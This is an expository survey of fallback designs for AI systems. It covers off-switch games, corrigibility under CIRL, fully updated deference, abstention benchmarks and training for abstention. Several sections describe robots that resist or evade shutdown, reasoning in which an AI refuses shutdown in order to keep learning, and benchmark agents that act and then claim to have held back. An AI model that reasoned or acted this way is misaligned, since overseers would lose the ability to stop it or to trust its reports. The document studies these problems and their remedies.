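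Minimax regret doesn't need a zero point, since it compares each option with the best available one. But this makes it sensitive to which options are available. Suppose someone leaves a gate open, so that the robot could also cut through a bed ten times as large and save three more steps than by crossing the small one. If flowers don't matter, going round the small bed is now 12 steps worse than the best route, instead of 9. The largest regret from crossing the small bed is still 11, which is now less than the largest regret from going round. So the robot crosses the small bed and ruins the customer's flowers, because of a short cut it would never take, whose largest regret is 188 steps.

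Both cautious rules therefore depend on a comparison that training can't supply. Designers who use worst-case planning have already chosen a default, perhaps without realizing it, and would do better to choose it deliberately.

### When a robot has reason to accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the chance to learn more can also give a robot its own reason to let a person stop it. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, switching off is worth 0, and the robot doesn't know U.

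The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative. If the person is rational, she allows the action only when it helps her, and

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. We can apply it to the flower bed by letting a veto mean "go round". Crossing is then worth 9, 5 or −11 steps, so the two terms are 14/3 and 11/3, and Δ is 3.67. This equals the value of the customer's answer, because leaving the decision to her is a way of asking her.

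As the robot becomes more certain, it also tolerates fewer mistakes from the customer. If it gives 99% probability to a penalty of 0 and 1% to a penalty of 20, Δ falls to 0.11 steps. If she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Δ becomes negative and the robot would rather cross without giving her a say. With the original three candidates, that threshold was 44%.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

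Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and its slope π′ measures how well her decisions follow U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More doubt about U makes the first term larger, and a stronger opinion about U makes the robot expect a greater loss from each overruling.

This is sometimes the behaviour we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a car that was wrongly certain about how to drive would use the same calculation to dismiss an adult's objections.

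Designers could try to prevent this by keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The researchers found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

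### An error that the robot doesn't suspect

The off-switch results assume that the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximize a reward that depends on something only the human knows.

In Carey's game, the human knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to her, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. There is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error, so that it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but the risky action looks better to it for either value, so it takes that action whatever she says. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 per game.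 She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected result.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help on its own. The faulty robot ignores the command because it values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at either 2 or 54. The human does better if the designers hard-code obedience to the button, because she can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A sound robot takes the safe action and scores 1 for her. A faulty one starts on the risky course, but stops when it reaches the point where the button works, for a score of 0. Her average score is now 0.9.

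But the faulty robot may be able to reach its goal without passing through any state where the button works, and then the expected result is negative again. Carey considers two ways of removing the incentive to do this:

- Designers could give the robot a large reward for shutting down. A sound robot would then shut down too, and nobody would get anything from it.
- They could pay it exactly what it would expect to earn by carrying on, an approach called *utility indifference*. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the button has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because the robot can put the button's hardware to some other use.

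His choice of numbers makes the result more pessimistic. If the worst outcome were −10 instead of −50, the game would be worth about 0.95 to the human even without a shutdown button. The example still illustrates the danger of rare but very harmful errors, which are the main reason for having the button.

Carey concludes that the shutdown button should work even if the designers got the prior, the reward function or the list of actions wrong. He wants a small, simple module, ideally formally verifiable, that checks for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He considers this feasible but doesn't show how to build it.

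The shutdown game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates the stop from the rest of the objective, by treating the command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The robot would then have no more reason to ignore the command during a very valuable delivery than during a trivial one. But if this utility is part of the robot's reward function, a programmer could still get its sign wrong.

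### When the robot has learned all it can

A robot without programming errors could also stop deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization MIRI calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a horrified programmer rushes to switch it off.

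The AI can infer that blue paperclips were wrong. If its only options were to guess again or let the programmer switch it off, it might accept being switched off, because people would then pursue whatever they really want. But it can also refuse, learn everything it can about human preferences, and then act on what it learned. By its own standards, this is better than giving up control. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will settle on the wrong goal and have no further reason to listen to them.

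Astral Codex Ten published several objections from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell argues that a method for learning human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a huge number. He also argues that the AI would eventually let people switch it off. Yudkowsky accepts that such a method could be much simpler than a full description of human values, but he argues that it doesn't help with shutdown. People would need to stop the AI only if the method were flawed, and in that case they couldn't stop it.

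Others accept the conclusion and don't find it worrying. A contributor to *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, says if we could solve the other problems with this approach, the system would be "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would resist shutdown but would be doing the right thing. In another discussion, *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one commenter also treats permanent deference as unnecessary. Another says we lack a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what we can observe.

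Both sides can agree that an AI does no harm by ceasing to defer if its candidate objectives include the right one and its learning method is sound. They disagree about whether designers can rely on those conditions, and trade-off mismatches are a reason to doubt it. For example, a robot whose candidate objectives describe only grass and steps can learn everything about both and still be wrong about flowers.

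Learning can also stop before the robot is certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can infer only so much from watching someone if every best action under her true goal is also a best action under another goal. The one-step detour round the grass is an example, since it is right whether a cell is worth 3 steps or 5. If the robot has no other way of finding out, its remaining doubt doesn't make it defer, because it can act on the average.

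Deference based on uncertainty still protects people, but only from mistakes that the robot considers possible. To protect them from a sign error, a missing candidate objective or a bad learning method, the stop has to work without the robot's agreement.

### When help comes too late

Some choices must be made before a supervisor can answer. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 600 metres in the 20 seconds that a supervisor might need to reply. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) describes an unmanned patrol ship that protects merchant vessels from pirates. In one simulated scenario, pirates attack four vessels at once, the attacks last at most 30 minutes, and the ship can reach only one vessel in time.

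The system has to do something while it waits. If the designers haven't chosen a fallback, it will usually carry on with its current plan, even though the mismatch is a reason to doubt that plan. Jones and colleagues therefore say that a system must recognize a new conflict before it acts on its existing policy.

A computer can compare four routes in much less than a second, so even when a system can't safely stop and wait, a lack of time alone doesn't mean its interim response must be fixed in advance. The comparison takes longer if the system has to decide which facts are relevant and how reliable they are. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a tension between responding quickly and evaluating the situation properly. Designers need to choose an interim action in advance if the system can't finish that evaluation in time, or if they have no reason to trust the result.

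### The case for deciding on the spot

The main objection to a fixed fallback is that designers have to choose it for situations they can't foresee and so can't train the system to handle. Jones and colleagues argue that no amount of training or rule-writing can remove every conflict between a system's orders, the law and social norms. They want the system to recognize that a conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for relevant information, compare possible responses, and check that the chosen one is working.

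Their scenarios show what a fixed rule could miss. In one, pirates threaten a merchant vessel just as a patrol ship spots an unidentified object adrift. The patrol ship would normally inspect the object, which might be lost cargo or a danger to shipping, but if it did, the pirates would succeed. The ship carries a small aerial drone for tracking lifeboats. It can send the drone to mark the object with a beacon, deal with the pirates, and then return to the object. A list of fallbacks that contained only "inspect" or "pursue" would have left out this option.

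In another scenario, command sends a memo saying that merchant ships of all sizes now have water cannons to fend off pirates. A patrol ship that ignores the memo may protect a vessel that could have defended itself and leave a helpless one to the pirates. A rule written before the memo could not have taken it into account. But acting on new information also has risks. Jones and colleagues point out that the ship should give less weight to the same claim in a random social media post, so it needs a way to judge its sources.

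A system could also extend its own values to new situations. With Armstrong's concept extrapolation, a robot whose concept of a lawn had splintered would apply the old penalty to the new cases instead of stopping at every front garden. People do this routinely. A new employee told to keep off the lawn doesn't need to be told to keep off the flower beds too. A robot that could make such inferences reliably would be more useful than one that stopped, and often safer, since stopping can itself do damage.

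The evidence that systems can do this reliably is still thin. Jones and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which pirate attack to stop, in 1,000 simulated cases. Going to the nearest attack and going to the ship with the highest ransom both did worse than maximizing the expected ransom saved. This isn't surprising, because the researchers measured success by the ransom saved. The comparison shows that it helps to combine information about ransoms and distances, but not that people would want the ship to decide by ransom, a criterion that ignores the danger to the crews.

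Their rescue scenario even provides some support for fixed rules. A ship with urgent orders to return to port discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard, and it can search for only a limited time before it runs short of fuel. A policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning struck a reasonable balance over 1,000 simulated cases. But the ship sometimes turned back after spotting the sailor, which violates a widely held norm that rescue is a duty once the sailor has been seen. Adding a simple rule, never to leave a sailor the ship has spotted, prevented this and kept overall performance nearly the same. Designers could have fixed that rule in advance, although they might not have thought of it before seeing the simulation.

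Jones and colleagues set out requirements for such a system but don't claim to have built one that meets them. They identify seven kinds of knowledge it would need, such as how reliable its information is and what its equipment can do outside its usual role. None of the earlier work they reviewed covers all seven, and they don't claim the list is sufficient. They assumed the relevant knowledge was available and didn't study what people would decide in these scenarios.

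### The action, the trigger or the procedure

Even the most flexible design starts from something its designers fixed. The patrol ship needs its process for handling conflicts, and a robot that extends its concepts needs a method for extending them. The arguments about averages and hidden defaults imply only that designers should choose this procedure deliberately, including what it counts as zero and which options it compares. Designers can still let the system work out the action itself.

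The *trigger*, the condition that starts the fallback, needs more protection. Carey examines an earlier proposal in which a robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human permanently. He then supposes a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as one. The human always orders the better action, and the robot, unable to tell the two apart, concludes that its predictions are perfect. Once the trial ends, it always takes the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would pass its own test and then ignore every shutdown command.

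At least one trigger should therefore work even if the robot's reward function, its candidates and its categories are all wrong. A person's command can do this if a separate module receives it. A time limit or a boundary on the map can too, though neither will detect every mismatch.

Whether designers should also fix the *action* depends on what has gone wrong. Reasoning about the new situation can improve the response of a system that lacks facts, as the patrol ship did before the memo about water cannons, but better reasoning makes a system with the wrong values more effective at pursuing them. Carey's faulty robot gets round the button by reasoning well. A system may not be able to tell which case it is in, because one with a sign error also believes that it is making a sensible exception.

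This favours fixing the action in advance for direct commands to stop and for choices that could cause serious harm before anyone can intervene. In other cases, the system can safely work out more of what to do itself, as long as its conclusions can't cancel the stop. The patrol ship could decide which merchant vessel to protect, but it would have to break off when command told it to. The delivery robot could stop at the flower bed, notice a path behind the houses, and suggest it to the customer while it waits.

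## What makes a fallback safe and usable?

A fallback is safe if it does little harm in the situations where the system will use it. The delivery robot can safely stop at a flower bed because nothing gets worse while it waits, but stopping halfway across a road would create a new danger. To be usable, a fallback must also leave the system free to do its job most of the time. A robot that stopped at every red front door would never damage a flower, but it would stop too often to be useful for deliveries.

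### Stopping, quitting, handing over and switching

The simplest fallback is to do nothing and wait. A system can also quit the task, hand over to a person, or switch to a simpler controller that people have already checked. Each option depends on something that designers have to confirm beforehand:

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | a situation that stays safe without any action | in moving traffic, or with urgent medicine on board |
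| Quit the task | work that can safely stay unfinished | between two steps that belong together |
| Hand over | a person who is ready and understands the situation | when the person needs more time than there is |
| Switch to a simple controller | evidence that the controller works in these conditions | when it relies on the same faulty sensors or the same wrong exchange rate |

Quitting a task can cause harm even when it looks safe. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with booking tools whose user wants to cancel a flight and take a window seat on the next departure. Some leading models cancelled the flight first and then found no suitable seat. If a model quits at that point, the user has no flight. It should have looked for a seat before cancelling.

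Quitting therefore works best before the first step that the system can't undo. After that step, it may be safer to finish the job or put things back as they were, and both take some skill.

### When a car can't just stop

J3016, SAE International's standard for automated driving, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. If the car is about to leave that domain, or if something breaks, it needs a fallback. The fallback is meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

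Some automated cars prompt a person to take over, and that person has to stay ready to do so. At higher levels of automation, the car must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. It might stop in its lane or move out of traffic first, depending on what has failed and where the car is.

Stopping also takes time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. It has to keep steering while it brakes, possibly in the fog or snow that triggered the fallback. If it starts to brake only when visibility has fallen to 100 metres, it can't stop within the distance it can see. Designers therefore have to set the limits of the domain so that the fallback still works a little way beyond them.

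A car's operational design domain, the list of conditions it is designed to drive in, is a good trigger for a fallback in bad weather or on unsuitable roads, because the car can check for these directly, but it is a poor trigger for trade-off mismatches, which can occur when every listed condition holds. For example, on a dry road in daylight, a car might have to choose between blocking an ambulance and mounting an empty pavement, and its training might not have settled which to do.

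### How sensitive should the trigger be?

A trigger can make two kinds of error. A *miss* lets the system carry on when it should have fallen back, and a *false alarm* makes it fall back for nothing. If the system can estimate the probability p that carrying on would be a mistake, the best threshold is easy to work out. We write h for the harm of a miss and c for the cost of a false alarm. Carrying on has an expected cost of p · h, and falling back has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c, so the system should fall back when

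p > c / (c + h)

If a needless stop is as bad as 5 extra steps (c = 5) and a missed mistake is as bad as 95 (h = 95), the robot should stop whenever the probability of a mistake, p, is above 5%. The ratio of c to h is itself an exchange rate, so designers who distrust the robot's exchange rates should set this one themselves.

Most detectors produce a score instead of a reliable probability, so designers need another way to choose the threshold. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) sets the threshold by the share of misses that the designers will tolerate. The system is a learned controller that adjusts generators, batteries and other equipment in a local power network to keep costs low and voltages within limits. In unfamiliar conditions, such as a surge in demand during a heatwave, it hands over to a conventional optimizer, which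 finds the cheapest settings within the network's limits for the current time step.

The trigger uses several neural networks that predict how much reward the controller's next action will eventually bring. Each network runs several times with random parts switched off, and every run produces a whole distribution of possible rewards. Zhang uses these distributions to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is the average variance within each prediction, which reflects ordinary randomness such as passing clouds. The other is the disagreement between predictions, which suggests that conditions are unfamiliar:

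disagreement = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P\*)²

Here B is the number of predictions, P_b is one of them, and P\* is a central distribution that averages them all. W₂ measures how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose two networks each make a bell-shaped prediction. If both predictions have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the average variance is 25 and the disagreement is 0. The outcome is uncertain, but both networks make the same prediction. If one prediction has a mean of 5 and the other a mean of 15, both with a standard deviation of 1, the average variance is 1 and the disagreement is 25. Only the second case should trigger the fallback.

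To set the threshold, Zhang collects *critical states*, simulated situations where the learned controller does much worse than a reference policy. If the designers will tolerate missing 10% of these states, Zhang sets the threshold so that only 10% of them score below it.

With that setting, the optimizer took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaking network limits. When Zhang raised the tolerated share of misses to 20%, the optimizer took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess. A company might reasonably ask why it needs a learned controller that hands over in most episodes. Zhang's reason for keeping it is that it acts quickly in familiar conditions.

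The disagreement score was much better than four standard novelty detectors at picking out harmful episodes, though only about as good at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, where 1 means a perfect match, while the detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22. A trigger that measures likely damage should therefore produce fewer false alarms.

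All of this took place in simulation, and the critical states came from artificial disruptions such as demand surges and solar power failures. The 10% limit on misses therefore holds only for states like those. The raw scores also differ between training runs, so designers have to set the threshold again whenever they retrain the controller.

A more basic problem is that the networks all learned from the same reward function, so their disagreement can't reveal a wrong exchange rate in it. Another of Zhang's experiments shows how much these rates matter. When the penalty for voltage violations rose from 0.75 to 2 times the penalty for overloaded lines, voltage violations fell by about two thirds on average, while overloading nearly tripled.

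False alarms are also a bigger problem when real mismatches are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 of the delivery robot's choices is a real mismatch, and its detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary choices. In 10,000 choices, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. This may be tolerable if the fallback is to send the customer a picture, but not if the robot returns to the depot each time. Designers can set a low alarm threshold for a fallback that causes little disruption and a higher one for a more disruptive fallback.

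### Learning when to abstain without a mentor

A system with no mentor to ask must find out by itself where it can safely act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, worked out when this is possible. Their agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. At each of T steps, it sees a situation and either commits (follows that policy) or abstains.

Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent learns the result only if it commits, so it can't discover by abstaining that it was too cautious. Liaw and Plaut also need an assumption much like local generalization: the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a typical training situation, where committing earns a positive reward.

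They first prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step, as a trial-and-error learner might, can have an infinite expected loss.

Their second result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose an agent acts over T steps, and every situation it meets is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing either always earns 1 or always loses L · T − 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. If it commits even once to find out, it loses (L · T − 1)/2 on average. If it never commits, it misses out on T/2 on average. Its expected loss grows in proportion to T either way, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per step will shrink to zero.

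Between these extremes, a cautious agent can learn. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and averages the rewards it has received in each one. It commits in a cube until the evidence shows that committing there does harm, then always abstains there.

The agent still makes mistakes inside the trusted region, and it may need several in the same cube before it stops making them there. The radius limits how bad each one can be. In a run of a million steps, ln T is about 14, so a single mistake does at most about 14 · L of harm. This suits a robot that is allowed to leave a few muddy wheel marks while it learns.

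Liaw and Plaut prove that the total regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

Here n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term comes from learning inside the trusted region, and the second from opportunities the agent misses by abstaining outside it. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

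The guarantee is of little use for runs of realistic length. If we ignore constant factors, then in the easiest case (n = 1 and L + σ² = 1) the first term allows a loss of about 1.9 per step over a million steps. An agent that always abstained could lose at most 1 per step. The bound falls below that only after more than 20 million steps, and it is worse in higher dimensions. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

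The assumptions also limit where the result applies. The agent has to know L and σ, and the distribution of situations can't drift. Most importantly, abstaining must be safe everywhere, so the result doesn't cover a car on a motorway.

### How much should abstaining be worth?

Designers can encourage abstention by giving it a small bonus, and Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Abstention* that the right size depends on how far outcomes might shift after training. They study policies that use past records to choose between two treatments for each patient, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. A policy can instead abstain and earn the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p.

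Now suppose the outcomes in deployment can differ from those in the records by a distance of up to α. The lowest value that a policy could then have is

(its value in the records with a bonus of α/2) − α

The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one that earns the most with a bonus of p = α/2. A policy that commits to one treatment loses the full α if that treatment gets worse by α, while a policy that chooses at random loses only α/2 on average, because it has an even chance of picking the other treatment.

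Suppose α = 0.1 and the records give the first treatment an average outcome of 0.60 and the second 0.54. Committing to the first could give an average as low as 0.50. A random choice averages 0.57 in the records and could fall to 0.52, so its worst case is better. If the second treatment's average were 0.46, the random choice could fall to 0.48, and the policy should commit to the first treatment. In general, the policy should abstain when the two treatments' recorded averages differ by less than α.

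"Abstaining" here means tossing a coin between two treatments rather than doing nothing. Over thousands of patients, the coin tosses limit the damage from a shift. A robot that decided by coin toss what to do with one flower bed would still have an even chance of ruining it. The equivalence helps in setting a bonus when the same kind of choice recurs many times, but it doesn't show that a fallback is safe for a single irreversible choice.

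Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm for learning such policies is easier to apply here. It finds the policy that did best on one half of the records, collects the others that did nearly as well, and allows abstention only where at least one of them disagrees with the best policy. This is similar to checking whether compatible reward functions lead to different choices.

Sawarni and colleagues also tried a version that follows an existing treatment policy whenever the learned policy abstains. Designers adopt the combined policy only if separate data show with 95% confidence that it improves on the existing one. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, the share of wrong adoptions stayed at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. A delivery company could use the same procedure to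 add a learned policy to one it already trusts.

### Telling a language model that it may quit

Language models that act through software tools can often abstain by not calling a tool. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that, by default, they tend to act even when there are signs of danger. Its remedy is to add a short statement to the prompt that the agent can quit, and should do so if it can't rule out negative consequences.

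This raised the average safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 on a similar scale. An agent that took the instruction literally would hardly ever act, because almost any action might have some bad consequence. The small loss in helpfulness suggests that the models weighed how serious and likely the consequences were, so the fallback still relies on the model's own judgement about trade-offs.

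The improvement is large for such an easy change. However, the experiments used only one benchmark, ToolEmu, which simulates the tools. Quitting is also a crude response to an ambiguous request, since asking the user one question might resolve it.

### Testing whether agents know when to abstain

An agent that refuses everything would do well on a test with only dangerous tasks. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by writing tasks in pairs. In one version, the agent should act. The other version contains one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory sources, and the agent must explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. One that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

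The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. A program checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, and a language model judges its final message. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
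| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same overall score, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at doing the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining. Across the 17 models, success on one version of a pair barely predicted success on the other. Later models may do better, but earlier progress was uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at abstaining.

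The type of problem made a large difference. Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the change was a missing tool, but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. When the user's own requirements contradicted each other, models completed 90% of the normal tasks but abstained in only 41% of the contradictory ones. Contradictory requirements are the closest case to a trade-off mismatch, because the agent can satisfy one only by giving up another. Many models apparently chose between them without asking.

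The models were no more likely to abstain correctly in tasks that involved changes, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5%), than in tasks that only asked for information (61.8%). A prompt or training method that relies on a model to detect high stakes may therefore fail when the stakes are highest.

The failures would also cause different problems for users. In 17.8% of the cases where they should have abstained, the agents took no critical action but didn't say that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, they went ahead without a warning. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. The last failure is rare but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

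In 74% of the failures in tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, the agent had received a tool result that revealed the problem and carried on anyway. Better detection therefore wouldn't fix most of these failures. A separate program that blocks critical actions until certain checks have passed could stop some of these agents, whatever they concluded from the evidence.

The results are somewhat limited because each model tried each task once and language models wrote the tasks. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

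### Training a model to fall back

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model for a correct answer and gives it nothing otherwise. Even a wild guess then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious correction, giving the fallback a reward between those for success and error, often fails in practice.

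The first experiments used a small neural network in a maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal within 50 steps, c points for going to a safe square that was easy to reach, and nothing if it hit a wall or ran out of time. With c = 0.4, and at every other tested value from 0.3 upwards, the agent soon went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes. With c = 0.1, it almost stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving.

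For example, suppose a beginner agent solves a maze in 20% of its attempts and earns 1 point each time it succeeds. An attempt earns 0.2 points on average, so the agent does better by taking a safe square worth 0.4 points, but not one worth 0.1. If it learns to take the safe square every time, it never gets enough practice to make an attempt worthwhile. Training also loses its ability to correct the habit. Arora and colleagues prove that as the probability of one outcome approaches 1, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of the others.

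Their remedy is to maximize

(1 − c) · log p_S + c · log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. Because of the logarithms, a rare success counts for much more. Suppose c is 0.4, and an agent falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time. If it turns one more fallback in every hundred attempts into a success, its ordinary expected reward rises by only 0.006. The new objective rises by about 0.42, as much as it would if success rose from 40% to 80% with the same error rate.

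In the maze, this produced more successes and fewer errors than the other methods Arora and colleagues tried. They then trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where the fallback was to decline to answer. An instruction after each problem told the model how cautious to be, and each instruction had its own value of c.

On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious one cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model solved at most 20.9% of the problems under the boldest instruction, so it must have declined at least 73% under the most cautious one. Its answers became much more trustworthy, although it was no better at mathematics.

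But the new objective still allows attempts that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability q whenever it tries a task, and can only choose how often to try. If q is less than c, it maximizes its ordinary expected reward by never trying, but it maximizes the new objective by trying in a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of cases. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that means trying a quarter of the time and making an error in 20% of all cases. The mathematics model did better, probably because it could judge each attempt as it reasoned. But a robot that usually stopped at flower beds and occasionally took a chance would still do lasting damage.

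Arora and colleagues also trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game. The player reveals squares on a grid and has to avoid hidden mines. Avoiding every mine without clearing the whole board counted as the fallback. They tested the trained models on 500 new puzzles:

| Training method | Reward for the fallback | Puzzles solved | Hit a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
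| New objective | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| New objective | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| New objective | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary method | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With a fallback reward of 0.5, the model solved more puzzles and hit fewer mines than the one trained only for success. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the model with the fallback in positions where it could still win. The model trained only for success hit most of its mines late in the game, because it had nothing to lose by taking risks once a win had become unlikely.

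Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. The mathematics model also took AbstentionBench, a set of questions in areas such as history and medicine, many of which have no proper answer. Its score for declining the right questions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.472 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

The method hasn't been tested on coding agents or long tasks. It also needs a reliable way to tell success from error during training. Mazes, mathematics problems and Minesweeper provide one, but a trade-off mismatch occurs where the designers' feedback doesn't determine which choice is right. A model that has learned to decline hard problems may still take an easy action whose trade-off is uncertain, such as driving across a flower bed.

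Designers could create such cases on purpose, for example by including four-step detours in training and rewarding the robot only for stopping to ask. They would then have to test whether it also stops at its first flower bed, because it could have learned to ask only about four-step detours.
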